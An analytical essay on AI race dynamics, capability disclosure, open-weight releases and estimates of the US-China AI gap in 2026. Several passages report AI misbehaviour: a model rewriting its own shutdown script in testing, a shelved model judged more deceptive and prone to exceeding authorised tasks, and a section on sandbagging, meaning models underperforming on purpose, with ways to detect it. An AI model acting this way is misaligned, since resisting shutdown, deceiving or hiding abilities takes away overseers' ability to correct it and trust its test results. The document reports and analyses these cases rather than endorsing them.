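Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, asked whether a race is safer when each state knows the other's capability. In their model, two states compete to introduce a powerful military technology, which could be an advanced AI system. Each starts with a capability x, drawn at random from a range between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is

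k = x − s.

The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 77 percent when m is 6.

The winner introduces the technology successfully with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with a payoff of 0. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity, or how bad it is to lose.

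If both capabilities are public and m is so large that the state with the better performance always wins, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. A lead of only 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of disaster, because the leader gives up more safety to stay ahead.

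Publishing capabilities therefore leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, and to take more risks if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless a small lead is very decisive. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, this reverses when m is about 6. A race in which states do not know even their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

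They illustrate the model partly with a case in which a state exaggerated its capability. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. But Moscow did not prove the claim, and the Americans built faster because they believed they were behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking a race.

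These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, since the countries differed in many other ways. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be higher when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, as is the case for much of AI development. If they are right, a published claim that China is close would be more dangerous. However, the model has only one race with one prize, whereas AI laboratories have so far overtaken one another repeatedly.

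### Safety warnings that tell a rival about progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume from the start whether states can see each other's capabilities. In Ding's November 2026 paper, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and chooses what to reveal. A public warning would help defenders, for instance by getting them to repair vulnerable software, but would also suggest to a rival that the laboratory is advanced. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own research.

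The paper's three main assumptions are that advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangerous capabilities, that they lose more than others if a rival speeds up, and that the warning proves only the danger and includes no test scores. In Ding's example, 70 percent of the laboratories with evidence of dangerous capabilities are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks a laboratory is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced.

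If all these laboratories issued warnings, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories would then mostly stay silent, and the remaining warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. In equilibrium, advanced laboratories warn less often than others, and the rival speeds up only some of the time. The table compares rewards for warning, such as subsidies or publicity, and then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but is invisible to the rival.

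| | Modest reward | Large reward | Modest reward and confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

A large reward leads to more warnings but makes the world less safe, because the rival now always speeds up. The confidential channel works much better. Of the advanced laboratories that report, about a third use it. A public warning still implies a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced, as it did with the modest reward alone, but the rival speeds up far less often. If the rival sped up more often, all the advanced laboratories would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer be worth acting on.

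Ding also proved that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower chance of an accident, because the laboratory would not otherwise accept the competitive disadvantage. An outside reward for warning removes this guarantee. News of a lead too large for the rival to close would discourage the rival instead.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. There is some evidence that rivals respond to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

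### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but made it available only to selected partners, for defensive security work. It had used an early version internally since 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributed the restriction to the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said its formal safety policy had not required the restriction.

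Anthropic revealed the capability but concealed the sensitive details, much as Holmes recommended. It published benchmark scores and, according to Ding, reported unrepaired flaws privately to the people who could fix them. In Ding's model, a warning proves only the danger. The model fits this case imperfectly because rivals could learn about Anthropic's progress directly from the scores.

Willison found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable. Ding quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the presentation "fear-based marketing". Publicity is one of the outside rewards that would remove the guarantee in Ding's model, but Altman leads a competitor and so had a reason to play down the announcement. Both descriptions may be partly true, but neither suggests that Anthropic restricted the model to influence diplomacy.

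Anthropic released a Mythos-class model for general use on 9 June under the name Fable 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic gave selected partners a more permissive version, Mythos 5.

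Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

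*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported Anthropic's account by confirming that the controls had been relaxed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautiously reported two other explanations, neither of which the government has confirmed. Anonymous sources said officials feared that a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos, and some outlets thought worries about foreign competition had sped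 up the reversal.

For 19 days, a comparison of publicly available models would have left out one of the strongest American systems. China would have looked closer to the United States even though no Chinese model had improved.

### OpenAI's delayed models and selected results

OpenAI's delays in 2026 show the difference between holding back a finished model and slowing research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

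OpenAI had also paused certain frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face. It said it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. A finished but unreleased model is a real capability that public rankings miss, whereas a pause in training reduces a developer's actual lead as well as its public one.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This explanation is fairly believable because a firm preparing to sell shares has little to gain by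 inventing such faults.

In October OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported that they included solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The release comes close to meeting the conditions for unravelling, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. About 45 percent of the papers included proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

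The solved problems prove that the model could do remarkable mathematics. Anyone using the results as a capability indicator also needs to know how many problems it tried, because the total helps to show how reliably it could do so. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the number at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, which means the model made progress on roughly 9 percent.

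### The dispute over cryptographic findings

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

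Green and Long's two conditions do not settle this case. Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, which in their framework favours revealing a weakness. But the United States and its allies may depend on the same method, so publishing the flaw could hurt them before they switched to another. An intelligence agency might ask for secrecy to protect those users or to exploit the flaw, and the request alone is not evidence of either motive.

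*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives only limited time for repairs, and its value depends on how quickly people make them.

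### DeepSeek's early access for Huawei

DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to adapt its software to a prerelease version of V4 but gave Nvidia and AMD no such opportunity, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. Developers usually let chipmakers prepare before a major release. Reuters did not report a reason for DeepSeek's decision.

Beijing had asked Chinese AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, so the choice may have been political. It may also have been practical, since DeepSeek was reportedly adapting V4 to Huawei's chips and needed Huawei's engineers for that work. But the practical reason would not explain why DeepSeek left out the American companies. The article described the decision as perhaps "more symbolic than significant".

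Early access could still distort a comparison of chips. If Huawei's engineers had a month to speed up a model on their chips and Nvidia's had none, tests on launch day would partly measure preparation time, and Huawei's chips would look better than they would after Nvidia had caught up. Testers could detect this by repeating the comparison a few weeks later. Early access would affect speed and cost, but there is no obvious reason it would change how many benchmark tasks the model solved.

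### Deliberate underperformance on tests

Actors can also hide a model's ability by letting it do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might use poor test conditions or train the model to fail certain tasks. A model might also underperform because of something it learned in training that its developer did not intend. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for potential sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score alone does not prove sandbagging, but evaluators can look for unexplained differences in scores on similar tasks, or check whether a little extra training produces a sudden improvement.

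### Correcting a public lead for holding time

Holding time is the period between a model first working inside a laboratory and its public release. It affects any lag that analysts calculate from release dates. The correction is

true lead = public lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

Claude Mythos Preview provides real dates for the leader's side. Anthropic had an early version in use on 24 February and released a model of that class to the public on 9 June, 105 days later. Suppose a rival has an equally capable model working on 10 October and releases it on 9 November, after holding it for 30 days. The public lead is the 153 days between the two releases, but the true lead is

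153 + 105 − 30 = 228 days.

An analyst who counted the restricted launch on 7 April as the release would get a public lead of 216 days and a holding time of 42 days. The true lead would still be 228 days. Two analysts can therefore report public leads of about five and seven months from the same events, depending on whether they count a restricted launch as a release.

The 105-day figure is probably too high, because the February version was early and Fable 5 may have been better than Mythos Preview when it came out. But Fable's safeguards blocked some of the abilities that had made Mythos Preview remarkable, so the public did not get everything the partners had.

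The correction can also shrink a lead. Some version of DeepSeek's V4 existed about two months before its April release, and the US Commerce Department's evaluators put the released model about eight months behind the frontier. If the American model it matched was held for one month before release, and the early V4 was already as good as the final one, the true lead would be 8 + 1 − 2, or seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows these holding times. If the American developer held its model for zero to four months, and DeepSeek held V4 for zero to two, the true lead could be six to twelve months.

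Even a perfect correction applies only to capability levels that both sides have reached and made public. It cannot be used to measure the gap between the best models now inside American and Chinese laboratories, because outsiders do not know how good those models are.

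## Open-weight releases as evidence of national capability

An open-weight release is strong evidence of what a country's developers can do, because outsiders can download the model and run it. They cannot test the models that laboratories keep to themselves. The evidence is credible whether or not developers give up anything by releasing a model, and most Chinese developers probably give up little or nothing.

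### What makes a signal credible

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked why employers might pay more for education even if it made nobody a better worker. In his example, a worker's output is worth either 1 or 2, and employers cannot tell which. They pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, e, and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs a weak worker e but a strong worker only e/2, because strong workers find studying easier.

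The education raises a worker's pay by 1. If e is 1.5, a weak worker would have to spend 1.5 to get that rise and doesn't bother, while a strong worker spends 0.75 and studies. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. The general condition is

cost to the capable < gain from being thought capable < cost to the incapable.

An act that meets this condition is a costly signal, although the difference in cost between strong and weak laboratories matters more than the cost itself. Either kind of laboratory can boast in a press release with equally little effort or expense. If both want to look capable, both will boast, and the audience learns nothing. Economists call this cheap talk. It can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing, but a developer and a foreign export-control office seldom do.

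The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to international crises in 1997 and distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover whatever happens next, such as by building extra forces. It ties its hands when it does something that will harm it only if it backs down, such as making a public threat that its leader would be embarrassed to abandon.

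Patell and Guest (2026) used this distinction in *Demonstrating Restraint* to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise would tie its hands only if breaking it would hurt even an aggressive government more than it helped. Otherwise, an aggressive government would make the same promise and wait to break it.

An AI developer incurs sunk costs when it trains a very large model, but the spending alone is a poor signal of skill because a rich, mediocre laboratory can spend as much as a good one. A developer ties its hands when it announces a release date for a model's weights, because missing the date would annoy the programmers it hopes to attract.

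Publishing a model's weights demonstrates capability, whereas Fearon's states wanted to show how much they cared about a dispute, which a state can fake if it is willing to pay. A laboratory that cannot train a good model has none to publish unless it steals or copies one, so its cost of sending the signal is otherwise effectively infinite. Spence's condition, that the signal must cost less capable senders more, then holds even if the capable laboratory loses nothing by publishing or makes money from it.

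Foreign governments may also treat a company's release as a signal from its country, whether or not that country's government had any part in it. Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities", according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

### Why a release can be profitable

A release is verifiable because outsiders can test the weights. It is costly only if the developer gives up more than it gains:

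net gain = value of new users, feedback and reputation − revenue lost − secrets revealed − control lost.

Suppose a leading laboratory sells $10 billion of access to its model a year. If it published the weights, other companies could host the model more cheaply and take a fifth of those sales. The laboratory would lose $2 billion in sales and gain publicity worth $1 billion, a net loss of $1 billion. A trailing laboratory with sales of $200 million might lose half of them but gain users and recruits worth $400 million, a net gain of $300 million.

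Chinese developers have mostly been followers. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which open weights and low prices lead to wide adoption, which helps developers improve their models and so leads to more adoption. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

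In testimony to the same commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) argued that China was competing for reach while American companies competed to build the most capable system at any cost. He noted that even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run these models on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Chinese laboratories could also earn money directly by charging cloud platforms to host their open-weight models, according to Goldman's view as reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). The models' openness also benefits Beijing. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reported that Xi's appearance at the Shanghai conference in July lent weight to a Chinese offer of AI as an "international public good". Lim and Wen thought the companies'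 openness suited that message but was not necessarily designed for it.

A developer does lose control of a model by publishing its weights, but much of the resulting harm falls on others. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer cannot withdraw published weights and that users can remove the model's safeguards. If criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers far more than the developer does. A foreign ministry that sees a release as generous may therefore overestimate the goodwill behind it, but it can still trust what the tests show about the model.

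### What downloaded weights prove

Good test results from downloaded weights prove that the developer had a model at least that capable by the release date. The model may be more capable than the results show, because testers may not find the best way to use it. UK AISI thought its own tests slightly underestimated open-weight models for this reason.

Developers can also weaken a model before they publish it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. The published model presumably understates what Moonshot can do in this area.

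Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model through its developer's service, but they have to trust the developer more than they would with a downloaded copy. The developer can see their questions, change the model between tests, or give a known evaluator a better model than ordinary customers get. With a downloaded copy, testers can keep their questions private and repeat a test on exactly the same model months later. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it did not show at first.

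Few outsiders can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so it takes about 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold them in memory. A government institute or a cloud company could obtain that many chips, but most university departments could not.

The weights leave several of the most politically important questions open.

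| Question | What the weights reveal | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did training cost? | The model's size, which allows a rough estimate if the amount of training data is also known | Records of computing time and spending |
| Which chips did the developer use? | At most, hints in the design | Purchase records or an inspection |
| Did the developer distil another model? | At most, similarities in style or mistakes | The training data, or account records from the other company |
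| Does the developer have a stronger model? | Nothing | A later release or a leak |

As the RAND commentary argued, one excellent model does not show that a country has enough chips to train many such models or serve them widely.

### Kimi K3 before and after its weights

Much of the world's reaction to Kimi K3 came between its launch on 16 July 2026 and 27 July, the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for web page and app design, a first for a Chinese model. Lim and Wen wrote that the launch contributed to a sharp sell-off in American and South Korean chip shares.

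On 18 July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". At the time, nobody outside Moonshot could have downloaded its Kimi K3 model and tested it. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Fedasiuk's judgement that a gap usually put at six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

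Fedasiuk's claim had some basis, because outsiders could already test K3 through Moonshot's service. British and American government evaluators published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. But UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once it could download the weights.

With the weights, testers could run three further checks. They could compare a downloaded copy with the hosted model, and a large difference would suggest that Moonshot's service used a different version or extra software. They could give the copy new tasks that Moonshot would never see. They could also repeat the July tests later, which would show whether a change in score came from the model or from the test.

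Moonshot followed the same pattern with K3.1 Pro, launching it on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. Maier warned that until the weights were released, "open-weight" described an intention and nobody outside the company could check its figures. The first point was fair, but the second was too strong, since Artificial Analysis had already run its own tests through Moonshot's service. According to UK AISI, Moonshot published the weights in November.

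Keeping such a promise makes the next one more believable. Breaking one that autumn would also have hurt Moonshot more than usual, because it was reportedly preparing to sell shares.

### UK AISI's estimates of the lag

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated from two kinds of test that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

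One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimated that its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table shows the closed models whose results came closest.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Months between releases |
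|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated attack | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 |

The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the tests. V4 Pro was further behind on the simulated attack. UK AISI gave the simulated attacks less weight because it had only a few of them, and because a model may stall due to poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also warned against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

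The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Developers set their own prices, so a low price may reflect a subsidy as well as an efficient model.

UK AISI's second comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), reported that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

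AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that both models used the same software, and that UK AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's service. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task.

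Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 in June, about four and a half months before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held".

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They approximate a comparison between China and the United States only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and China has no better closed models.

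### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say Chinese developers owe part of their success to distillation. Lohn told the commission in April that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese actors of training copies on their models' answers. The US government made its own accusations in April and September, and the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected them.

Chinese companies have answered more specifically. Moonshot denied Anthropic's allegation that it had forwarded requests, and DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* article that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web data, which probably included some AI-written text. That would be distillation only in a loose sense, and most developers that train on web pages do the same.

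The best evidence would be account records showing who sent the American models millions of questions, and how closely those questions resembled training data. The American companies that hold these records have a commercial interest in the accusation. Lohn also mentioned a leak of Anthropic's code, which contained a routine for corrupting models trained to copy its product. This indicates that Anthropic took the threat of copying seriously, but not that any particular company had copied its product.

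Test results offer indirect evidence of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws is consistent with distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. Its model could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks but not on hacking tests.

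K3 would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking, so the pattern is weak evidence. K3.1 Pro also weakens the argument. After three more months of training, it matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so Moonshot is unlikely to have copied many of its answers. But the networks test a wider range of skills than writing exploits, and K3.1 Pro may have learned some of them from other American models.

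Even if both sides agreed on the facts, they might not agree that distillation is theft. Lohn thought it unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage prohibit distillation. Senators had introduced a bill on the subject two weeks before he testified, but he doubted it was strong enough.

A distilled model that passes a test can still do the tasks, so the lower bound on capability stands whichever side is right. But distillation would change the forecast. A developer that depends on copying cannot overtake the models it copies by copying alone, and it would fall further behind if it lost access to them. Losing access would affect a developer that does its own research much less. If American companies block distillation and the lag then grows from five months to ten, that would be better evidence of dependence than any similarity between two models' answers,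 provided that chip supplies had not changed at the same time.

### If Chinese developers close their models

Since the release of R1, observers have predicted that Beijing would eventually push its developers to close their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that the open releases had still continued. Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, had reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent.

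By December, the clearest signs came from companies. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the November launch with the company's earlier flagships. The change is smaller than the comparison suggests, because Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen 2.5-Max in January 2025.

On 3 December, DeepSeek published rules requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. Downloaded weights do not include those filters, which is a good safety reason to treat the two kinds of release differently.

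Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will assign each model one of three levels in each of four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | It passes the usual safety tests |
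| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis and safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's limits |

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but the rules are strictest for the models that would reveal most about how close China is to the frontier. Suppose DeepSeek builds three models, one eight months behind the frontier, one five months behind and one level with it, and publishes the weights of only the first two. An analyst who relies on downloaded models will report a five-month lag when there is none.

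Delaying the release of weights has a similar effect. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch. Waiting three months instead would add almost three months to any lag measured from the release of weights.

MiniMax has gone further by releasing only a restricted version of its M4 model to the public. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that the company had restricted some of the model's abilities and would offer them only to selected research institutions in China. MiniMax said that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. Foreign testers cannot confirm this with the public version, but the company could prove it by publishing the method for breaking one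 of the schemes, which cryptographers could check without the model.

If laboratories generally moved to closed models, outsiders could still test hosted services, as government evaluators did with K3. But they could no longer repeat tests on a fixed copy, and a company could refuse foreign customers altogether. Analysts would then face the same uncertainty about Chinese laboratories that they already face about American ones, whose silence may reflect either weakness or a wish not to help rivals.

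It would also be hard to tell why a developer had stopped publishing its weights. Safety concerns or official pressure could explain it, but so could commercial success, since a developer that catches up with the frontier has more paying customers to lose by releasing its models. A Chinese developer that kept publishing its best weights after reaching the frontier would be making a real sacrifice, unlike most developers that have published weights so far.

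## Government evaluations and rival estimates of the US–China gap

DeepSeek published V4's weights, so the US government could run the model itself and choose the test questions. In May 2026, CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. Other estimates that year put the best Chinese models two to seven months behind, or 3 to 15 percent behind. The estimates could differ without anyone falsifying a result because the analysts used different tests, models and units.

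### What CAISI tested

CAISI (2026) tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to the set beforehand, so it could not drop a test after seeing the results. Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of abstract puzzles. A few outside parties may have seen the puzzles in that part.

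| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
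| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

V4's hacking score is less certain than the rest, because CAISI estimated it from only some of the test's tasks.

CAISI also checked whether a configuration error was making V4 look weak. It ran the model on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the longest reasoning mode. It then repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got 90 percent where DeepSeek had reported 90.1. A faulty copy of the model would probably have done worse. This result is weaker evidence that the hacking and software tests were set up properly, because in those tests a model works through many steps with tools, and CAISI had to supply the surrounding software and limit how much text each model could use.

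### From test results to months

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sit exams. Each AI model has a capability, θ (theta), and each task has a difficulty, δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ (sigma) is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its capability is higher by 1, and 88 percent when it is higher by 2. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. Because the method accounts for difficulty, a model is not rated lower just because its tests were harder. CAISI could therefore put 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks, although V4 was tested on only nine of them.

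On that scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, later said that every 400 points on the scale represents a tenfold increase. That makes the factor about 14 but hardly changes the chances of success.

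| Chance that V4 solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Each benchmark in CAISI's results mixes easy and hard tasks, so none shows a gap as wide as the one between 50 and 93 percent. Suppose V4 and GPT-5.5 both always solve one third of a test's tasks and never solve another third. If V4 solves half of the remaining tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 93 percent, their overall scores are 50 and 64 percent.

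CAISI converted V4's score into a lag by finding when American models had reached the same level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4. Over that period the American frontier rose from roughly 800 points to 1,260, or about 58 points a month. The statistical margin on V4's score, 28 points either way, therefore shifts the estimated lag by only about two weeks, much less than the choice of tests does.

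### Why V4 looked better on DeepSeek's tests

According to CAISI, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. Anthropic and OpenAI had released those models about two months earlier, so V4 was about two months behind on these benchmarks, compared with eight months on another set of tests.

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data, and it is more favorable to V4 than DeepSeek's own assessment. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months on reasoning. For work with software tools, it said that V4 had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 in internal tests and approached the level of Opus 4.5, models that Anthropic had released about seven and five months before V4, respectively. DeepSeek's main table also includes unfavorable results, with V4 ahead on eight of the 21 benchmarks that have scores for both V4 and Opus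 4.6.

Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for most of CAISI's result. On each, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39. None of the three appears in DeepSeek's table.

CAISI's method increased the influence of the hacking test, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain, so each counts for 20 percent, while PortBench counts for 10. Together the three tests make up half of V4's assessment, although they are a third of the benchmarks. Each mathematics test counts for less than 7 percent.

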